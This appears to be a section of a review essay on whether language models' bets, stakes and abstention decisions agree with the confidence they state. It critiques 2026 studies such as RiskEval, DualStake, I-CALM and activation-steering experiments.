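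A model that gives a probability and places a bet in one reply has less opportunity to revise its estimate in between. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected both from four AI agents before each of the tournament's 104 matches. The agents searched the web, gave probabilities for each team winning and for a draw, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money on one outcome. Ding and colleagues settled the bets at bookmakers' odds.

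The probabilities were nearly the same for all four agents. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. Their stakes were very different:

| Agent | Bets | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets against the market favourite | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
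| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 | 58% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | 5% | +10.3% |

Grok's stakes were a fair guide to its confidence, but Claude tended to stake slightly more when it was less confident. Claude's pattern can still be rational, because it staked more on unlikely outcomes that it thought the market had underpriced. That is the right approach for a bettor whose probabilities are better than the market's, but Claude's were not better, and it lost money.

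Grok's stakes were the best record of confidence, but they were less clearly good bets. Ding and colleagues call them "Kelly-like", and a Kelly bettor does stake more on favourites for the same gap between credence and price. With a credence 5 points above the price, for instance, it stakes 25% of capital at a price of 80% and 7% at a price of 25%. But a Kelly bettor stakes nothing when its credence is no higher than the price. Grok bet on every match, and the correlation between its stakes and its advantage over the market's probability was only 0.13. It seems to have used the stake mostly as another way to report its confidence.

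The returns are weak evidence here, since favourites won more often than the odds implied. Staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have returned 10.0%, almost the same as Grok's 10.3%, so Grok gained little or nothing by varying its stakes. Ding and colleagues' figures show that Grok made a 33% profit on its five bets against the market, which contradicts their conclusion that such bets lost money for every agent. They do not report whether larger stakes won more often, so the comparison shows how stakes related to stated confidence, but not how either related to accuracy within each agent's bets.

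At market odds, betting sensibly may conflict with recording confidence accurately, because a sensible stake also depends on the price of the bet. Even odds avoid this conflict because every bet has the same price.

### Stakes that models learn

A model can also learn from its past results how much to stake. Two methods from 2026 do this with different rewards, and neither reward is highest when the stake equals the model's credence.

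#### WALLA: betting on being better than the others

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use wagers to combine forecasts from several models. Each model submits its probabilities and a wager, and a model with twice the wager has twice the weight in the combined forecast. Once the correct answer is known, the model receives

$$\text{payout} = w\,(s-b-cw)$$

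Here *w* is the model's wager, *s* is its forecast's Brier-based score, and *b* is the average score of the other models, weighted by their wagers. The constant *c* sets a charge that grows with the square of the wager.

If the model's expected lead over the others' score is *A*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*². The best wager *w* is *A*/(2*c*), or zero if *A* is negative. In an older mechanism without the charge, the best wager was either zero or the maximum, so it could not produce graded weights. The model also cannot gain by misreporting its probabilities, because honest reports give the best expected Brier score and *b* depends only on the other models.

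The best wager therefore measures a model's expected advantage over the other models. For example, on a question with two options and *c* at 0.5, the value Luo and colleagues used, a model that is 90% sure of an answer should wager nothing if it expects the others to report 90% too. A model that is only 60% sure should wager 0.09 if it thinks the others are overconfident in reporting 90%.

Luo and colleagues train a small network for each language model to produce these wagers, rather than having the model write them. The network takes the model's internal state as input, and the model itself stays unchanged. After each question, they calculate the wager that would have been best in hindsight and adjust the network to bring its output closer to that value.

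This training target makes the wagers too large. If a model beats the others by 0.2 on half of the questions and loses by 0.2 on the rest, with no way to tell which is which, its expected advantage is zero and it should wager nothing. But the best wagers in hindsight are 0.2 when it wins and 0 when it loses, and the network learns their average, 0.1. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their target pushes wagers towards zero less strongly, and say this encourages models to keep taking part. The oversized wagers may explain why all four models had negative average payouts on MMLU, when never wagering would have earned them zero, though for two of them the loss was within the margin of error.

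The wagers were still useful as weights. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave four copies of a medical model the same research question but showed the relevant abstract to only one of them. Weighting the copies equally gave 71.7% accuracy, weighting them by the confidence in their forecasts gave 79.2%, and weighting them by learned wagers gave 87.0%. A central system with access to every model's internal state reached 87.8%.

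Learned wagers showed their clearest advantage over confidence on BayesX, an artificial forecasting task in which good evidence often makes a forecast less certain. One copy of a model saw the evidence, and the others did not. Weights based on confidence always ranked the informed copy last, while the learned wagers always ranked it first. A model that knows more than the others can have good reason to be unsure, and confidence alone would miss that it knows more.

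With four different models, however, confidence ranked the models better than learned wagers did on individual questions. The rank correlation between a model's weight and its score was 0.63 for confidence and 0.45 for wagers on MMLU, and 0.44 and 0.24 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Part of this advantage may be automatic, because when several models are right, the most confident one gets the best Brier score. The combined forecasts based on wagers were at least as accurate as those based on confidence, with 86.8% against 86.6% on MMLU and 81.2% against 74.4% on MedMCQA.

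#### DualStake: the confidence report as the stake

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, turn a stated confidence into a bet. They train agents that search Wikipedia several times before answering a question. An agent reports its confidence after the last search and again after its answer, and each report *c*, as a fraction of 1, is also a stake. Besides a reward for accuracy, the agent receives

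$$(2q-1)\,c$$

where *q* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with values in between for partly correct answers. Reports above 0.9 count as 0.9, and those below 0.1 count as 0.1.

As with other even-odds stakes, the best policy is to report at least 90% whenever credence is above 50% and at most 10% whenever it is below. An agent with a credence of 70%, for example, earns 0.28 on average by reporting 70% and 0.36 by reporting 90%. If training led a model to follow this policy completely, its percentages would contain no more information than a high or low bet. RLCR, described earlier, rewards calibration with the Brier score and creates no such incentive to exaggerate.

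In practice, the trained reports were about as good as RLCR's. The table shows averages over eight sets of questions.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy reward only | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 36.7% | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DualStake | 37.5% | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLCR | 36.8% | 0.134 | 0.664 | 0.221 |
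| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DualStake | 36.7% | 0.160 | 0.742 | 0.213 |

DualStake had a higher AUROC than RLCR for both models, so its reports separated right answers from wrong ones better. But DualStake also trains two reports per question, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the form of the reward. When Xu and colleagues trained only the report after the answer, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.700, still slightly above RLCR's.

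Xu and colleagues say that limits of 0.1 and 0.9 prevent extreme reports. Their main evidence is unreliable because the published averages for DualStake without limits are identical to those for training with the accuracy reward alone, which suggests a copying error. When they trained only the report after the answer, the limits lowered the ECE from 0.221 to 0.172. Narrower limits, such as 0.3 and 0.7, improved calibration further but reduced discrimination.

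The reports work better as a ranking than as probabilities. If Qwen2.5-7B had reported its overall accuracy on each set as its confidence for every question in that set, its average Brier score would have been about 0.211, slightly better than the 0.220 it achieved with DualStake.

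## Do models act on the confidence they report?

A bet is a coarse version of a percentage only if both reflect the same credence. If a model writes 95% for one answer and 60% for another, then bets high on the first and low on the second, its bets repeat part of what the percentages already showed. If the bets follow something else, such as a habit of always answering, they measure that instead. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the models' market bets often went against their earlier forecasts, but the models may have revised those forecasts after seeing the odds.

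The link between confidence and choice can fail in two ways. A model's choices may be unrelated to its confidence, or they may depend on its confidence but not on the payoffs, so that its confidence threshold stays the same when it should change. An experiment with fixed payoffs can detect only the first failure, so experimenters have to vary the payoffs to detect the second.

### Answering when mistakes cost points

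Answering a question under a stated penalty is a bet with known odds, and abstaining means declining the bet. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a test called RiskEval. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing, so the wager threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Varying λ from 0.1 to 100 moved the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. Ten models answered questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions). In a single response, each model either answered and stated its confidence or abstained.

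As the penalty rose, neither the models' stated confidence nor their abstention rate changed much. Steady confidence is correct, because a penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right, but the models should have abstained far more often. The table shows results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

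| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit its own confidence | Score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

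GPT-5 nano lost almost all its points by answering questions when its stated confidence was too low to justify it. That confidence averaged about 51%, so the model should have abstained on nearly every question. On GPQA, its choices matched its stated confidence only 0.5% of the time at these penalties.

Much of Qwen3-Next's loss, by contrast, came from inaccurate confidence reports. It reported 94% confidence on average but got roughly 12% of the answers right, so it would still have scored −0.37 if it had acted on that confidence.

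The higher scores in the last column, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign that the reports were useful, came mostly from abstaining more. A model needs no information about individual answers to do that. Abstaining every time scores 0, and on HLE all ten models would have scored below that by following their confidence. On GPQA, the best score from following confidence at high penalties was 0.007. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA is better evidence that the reports were informative, because it rose as the researchers discarded the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

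A model can sometimes score better by ignoring the confidence it reports. On GSM8K, GPT-5 nano reported 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time. Acting on its reports would have lowered its average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425.

The models' habit of reporting a few favourite numbers also makes this a hard test at high penalties, because the threshold moves only from 0.91 to 0.99 as the penalty rises from 10 to 100. A model that wrote 95 for every answer should answer everything up to a penalty of 19 and abstain on everything above that, so it could not adjust gradually even if it followed its reports exactly. But the models didn't make that sudden switch either.

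Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

### Prompts that made models more cautious

Other experiments have changed models' choices by stating payoffs or risks. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being correct is above 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the model had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had been right to abstain.

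On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without these instructions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. This 44-point difference is the same measure as the withdraw delta in Cacioli's battery.

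GPT-5 mini still did not follow the payoffs well. Abstaining earned 0.4 points, but its answers earned only 0.29 on average. It averaged about 0.34 points over all the questions, less than if it had never answered. With a simpler prompt that told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it would have averaged about 0.45 under the same payoffs, because it answered only 29% of the questions. But the simpler prompt made Meta's Llama 3 8B decline almost every question.

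Zong and colleagues also compared the models' choices with their percentages. They selected the answers with the highest stated confidence, matching the number the model chose to give under the full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, this separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the model's own choices did, by 48 points against 44. Averaged over three models, however, the choices did 28.7% better. This is close to a comparison of bets with numeric confidence, but the prompt behind the choices also included principles, so the result can't be attributed to the payoffs alone. When the researchers varied the parts of the prompt, the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect.

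*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) varied the risk of one answer instead of letting models opt out of answering. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the". Some prompts said that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A careful model should then require stronger evidence before giving that answer. All three models shifted their decision criterion (the amount of evidence they needed) in the appropriate direction.

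This shows that the models responded to the stated risk, but not that they used their confidence. A model could also shift its criterion by avoiding the risky answer at random, rather than mainly in doubtful cases.

#### Why a model may not work out the threshold

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous conference submission, suggests why stated payoffs often have little effect. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on four-option GPQA questions. When a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the models refused only 5% to 22% of questions. They refused only 6% to 42% even when a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise their score.

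The models then faced the same payoffs in a pure gamble, with a prize in one of four identical boxes. When they could win 1 point or lose 8, they refused to open a box at least 97% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the models' written explanations from each task. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the explanations for the gamble but in only 4 of those for the science questions, though all four of those calculations were correct.

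Skipping the calculation can also make a model too cautious. In one example, a model was 95% confident and stood to win 1 point if it was right or lose 8 if it was wrong. It decided that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering was worth 0.55 points on average. Models made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering the question, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

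### Searching, giving way and delegating

Many choices that depend on confidence, such as whether to look up an answer, don't involve points. Pal and colleagues asked seven models trivia questions and measured their confidence in the answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions and offered a search tool that would reliably return correct answers. They told the models to search only if unsure.

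Pal and colleagues measured whether models answered without searching more often as their confidence rose, and scored this relationship from −1 to +1. They did not set a correct confidence threshold for searching, because "unsure" could mean below 90% to one model and below 50% to another. Most models had positive but moderate scores. The score was about zero for Mistral Small's written percentages and Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities. Some models failed to search even when their confidence was close to zero.

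In another experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend an answer more often when it is more confident in it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini 2.5 models did no better than much smaller open models. The researchers measured confidence here from token probabilities and repeated sampling, so the results do not show whether models defend answers they would give a high confidence percentage.

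As with the market bets alone, better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the betting, search and user experiments, and was 0.69 for searching alone with written percentages. With seven models, both figures are very uncertain.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested models' choices without asking them to report confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it tries to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt includes earlier rounds that show how often the teammate is right. If the rate is 70%, the model should answer only when its own credence is above 0.7. This works like the no-loss gambling of Dienes and Seth, with a teammate in place of the card.

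Ackerman compared each model's choice of whether to answer a question with how it had done on the same question in an earlier test, after adjusting for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. Many models chose to answer more often when they had been right before, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation no higher than 0.3 for any model or question set.

A correct earlier answer is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can be right by luck. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how widely the model had spread its probability over the four options. Most of these models delegated more when the probability was more spread out, and the strongest correlation was almost 0.5. The correlation tended to be stronger in newer models.

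Almost all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they did adjust their thresholds. But some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered everything correctly and they had nothing to gain by answering themselves. A model's choices could follow its uncertainty from question to question even if it delegated far too rarely overall.

### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

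Confidence and choice could be correlated because hard questions affect both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tried to rule out this explanation by changing a model's internal state while keeping the question the same.

The experiment started with 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four answer options. GPT-4o first answered all of them, and the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. When that confidence was near 77%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time.

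GPT-4o did not filter out its errors very well by abstaining. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. Assuming it would have given its original answers to the rest, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

To test causation, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) they could read and change. They did this in four steps:

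1. They chose 25 questions on which the model was correct and strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it was correct but preferred its answer only slightly.
2. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction from low to high confidence.
3. They added a small amount of this direction to the activations while the model considered 500 new questions, or subtracted it.
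4. They recorded how often the model abstained.

The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, so the push changed how often the model answered far more than it changed how accurate the answers were.

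This is strong evidence that something in the model's activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstain option. The abstain option averaged 12% in the high-confidence group and 27% in the low-confidence group. The direction must therefore partly represent the tendency to choose "abstain", and shifting the activations along it would change abstention whatever else it represented.

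The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence between the options and 26% from a change in the rule for using that confidence. Their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and that probability largely determines whether the model abstains.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a direction in Gemma 4's activations that avoids much of this problem. The direction was taken after the model answered but before the prompt mentioned abstaining, and it was specific to the confidence the model would report. Pushing the model along this direction also changed how often it later abstained. Kumaran claims only that the written report and the choice to abstain share an internal source, not that the report causes the choice.

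### Do reports track correctness or commitment?

Kumaran's main experiment raises a problem for judging bets by how well they match percentages. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, either with ten labels or from 0 to 100. Later, without warning, they were given each answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or respond "I don't know".

For each model and question set, Kumaran calculated how well the confidence reports predicted that choice and how well they predicted whether the answer was correct:

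$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$$

The gap averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and confidence format. Token probabilities had no clear gap. They also identified correct answers better than reported confidence did in the four models without reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

A gap of this size does not by itself show that reports measure anything other than correctness. The calibrated model in the earlier 400-answer example would have a larger gap, 0.27, because its credences predict its bets at a threshold of 0.75 perfectly (an AUROC of 1) but predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.733. A choice based on a credence will follow it more closely than correctness does, because even an answer with a credence of 0.95 is sometimes wrong.

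Kumaran recognises this and tries to remove the part of each report that concerns correctness. Token probabilities predicted correctness best, so for the models without reasoning, the analysis subtracts whatever the reports had in common with those probabilities. What was left of the labelled reports still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

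Kumaran concludes that reports contain a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness. The rival explanation is that a report is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the report falls below a threshold. Kumaran argues that the leftover part of the report would then predict neither abstention nor correctness. But if the model acts on the noisy estimate, errors in the estimate also affect whether it abstains, so the leftover part would predict abstention but not correctness, as it did in the experiment.

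Suppose a model is too confident about films because it has read so much about them. Because it overestimates its chance of being right, it reports 95% confidence in its answer to a film question and chooses to show that answer to the user. The experiment shows that reports and choices share something unrelated to correctness, but it can't distinguish a willingness to commit from a mistaken belief about being right.

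This shared component supports using a bet as a coarse report of confidence, at least when the model bets on an answer it has already given. It also makes agreement between the bet and the stated percentage weak evidence that either is accurate. RiskEval's measures treat the stated percentage as the model's belief and count a choice as good if it fits that percentage. A model could write 95% for a random half of its answers and 60% for the rest, and match every bet to those percentages, but neither the bets nor the percentages would help anyone find its mistakes. An experimenter comparing the two formats therefore needs to check each against the correct answers.

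A model's choice of whether to abstain may be largely settled before the model is prompted to make it. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations from immediately after its answer, before the abstention prompt. The classifiers predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

### Could the report be the belief behind the choice?

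It is hard to say which choice a model's credence should lead to without knowing how the model values the possible outcomes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two tests that work without this information. The researchers first ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, then give it the same case in a separate conversation and ask it to choose an action.

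Their first test checks whether a model's action reveals anything about the patient that its reported probability does not. Suppose a model gives 60% for 200 patients, treats 100 of them and sends the others home. If 75 of the treated patients and 45 of the others turn out to have the condition, the model's choices reflected information that its reports left out. A model whose belief really was 60% for every patient could still treat some and not others, but its choices would be unrelated to who was ill.

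The other test, when there are two actions, is whether the model chooses treatment steadily more often, or steadily less often, as its reported probability rises. This allows for some randomness, and for a model that weighs one kind of mistake much more heavily than another, as long as its preferences stay the same from case to case.

A model that chose its reports and actions at random would pass the information test without holding any belief, because its actions would add no information to its reports. Yamin and colleagues therefore require both conditions. They prove that when both hold, an agent that roughly maximises its utility and believes what it reports could have produced the behaviour.

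In medical tasks covering four settings, the models' actions contained information that their reported probabilities left out. The amount was small for the strongest models, and they behaved almost as if they based their decisions on the probabilities they reported.

Rounding could account for some of the missing information. If a model reports 95 whether its credence is 0.92 or 0.97, but acts only at 0.97, its actions carry information about its credence that the reported number omits. Random variation between the two conversations could have a similar effect, because it would make a single report an imprecise measure of the belief.

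The same approach would work for wagers, and the experimenter would not need to know how much the model dislikes losses. Among the answers that a model rates at 95%, the experimenter could check whether those with high bets are right more often than those with low bets. If they are, the bet adds information to the percentage. If high bets become more common as the percentage rises but don't improve predictions of accuracy beyond what the percentage provides, the bet is a coarse version of the reported confidence.

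### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments tested different things. Kumaran found that models with no stated payoffs mostly commit to the answers they are most confident in. RiskEval tested whether models become more selective as the penalty rises, and found that they mostly don't. A model that always answers when its credence is above 0.5, whatever the penalty, would produce both results.

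How the prompt presents the threshold also matters. RiskEval gives only the payoffs. In its last part, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, such as 70%, and the models adjusted how often they abstained. Such an instruction would be much easier for models to follow if they rarely calculate expected values while answering science questions.

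But the effect of a stated threshold depends on how the prompt is worded. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when it was free to choose whether to answer. These decisions make sense for studying how abstention works, but they make models look more responsive than they would in a test like RiskEval, which kept models that hardly abstained.

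Newer models do not always act on their confidence more consistently. Ackerman found improvement over time, but RiskEval found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, which are newer than most of the models in the Delegate Game, responded little to penalties. GPT-5 mini did become much more cautious in the *I-CALM* experiment, where abstaining earned points, so the difference between these two results probably comes from the prompt or the questions rather than the model's age.

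Reasoning does not seem to solve the problem either. On HLE, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored better with reasoning than without, but its choices matched its stated confidence less often (12% compared with 18%). The gap Kumaran measured was about the same size in models with and without reasoning. Models in the Delegate Game seemed to do worse when they reasoned first, but this may be a measurement problem, because by the end of their reasoning they gave nearly all the probability to one option.

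RiskEval found one of the weakest links between confidence and choice, even though it asked for both in one response. When they are asked for in separate conversations, the model may change its answer between the two. When GPT-4o saw the same questions again with an option to abstain, its original answer was still its preferred one of the four in only 82% of cases. In Pal and colleagues' search experiment, a model could therefore report low confidence in one answer and then decline to search because it had thought of a better one. Kumaran avoided this problem by showing the model its original answer when it made its choice, and an experiment that compares bets with percentages would need to do the same.
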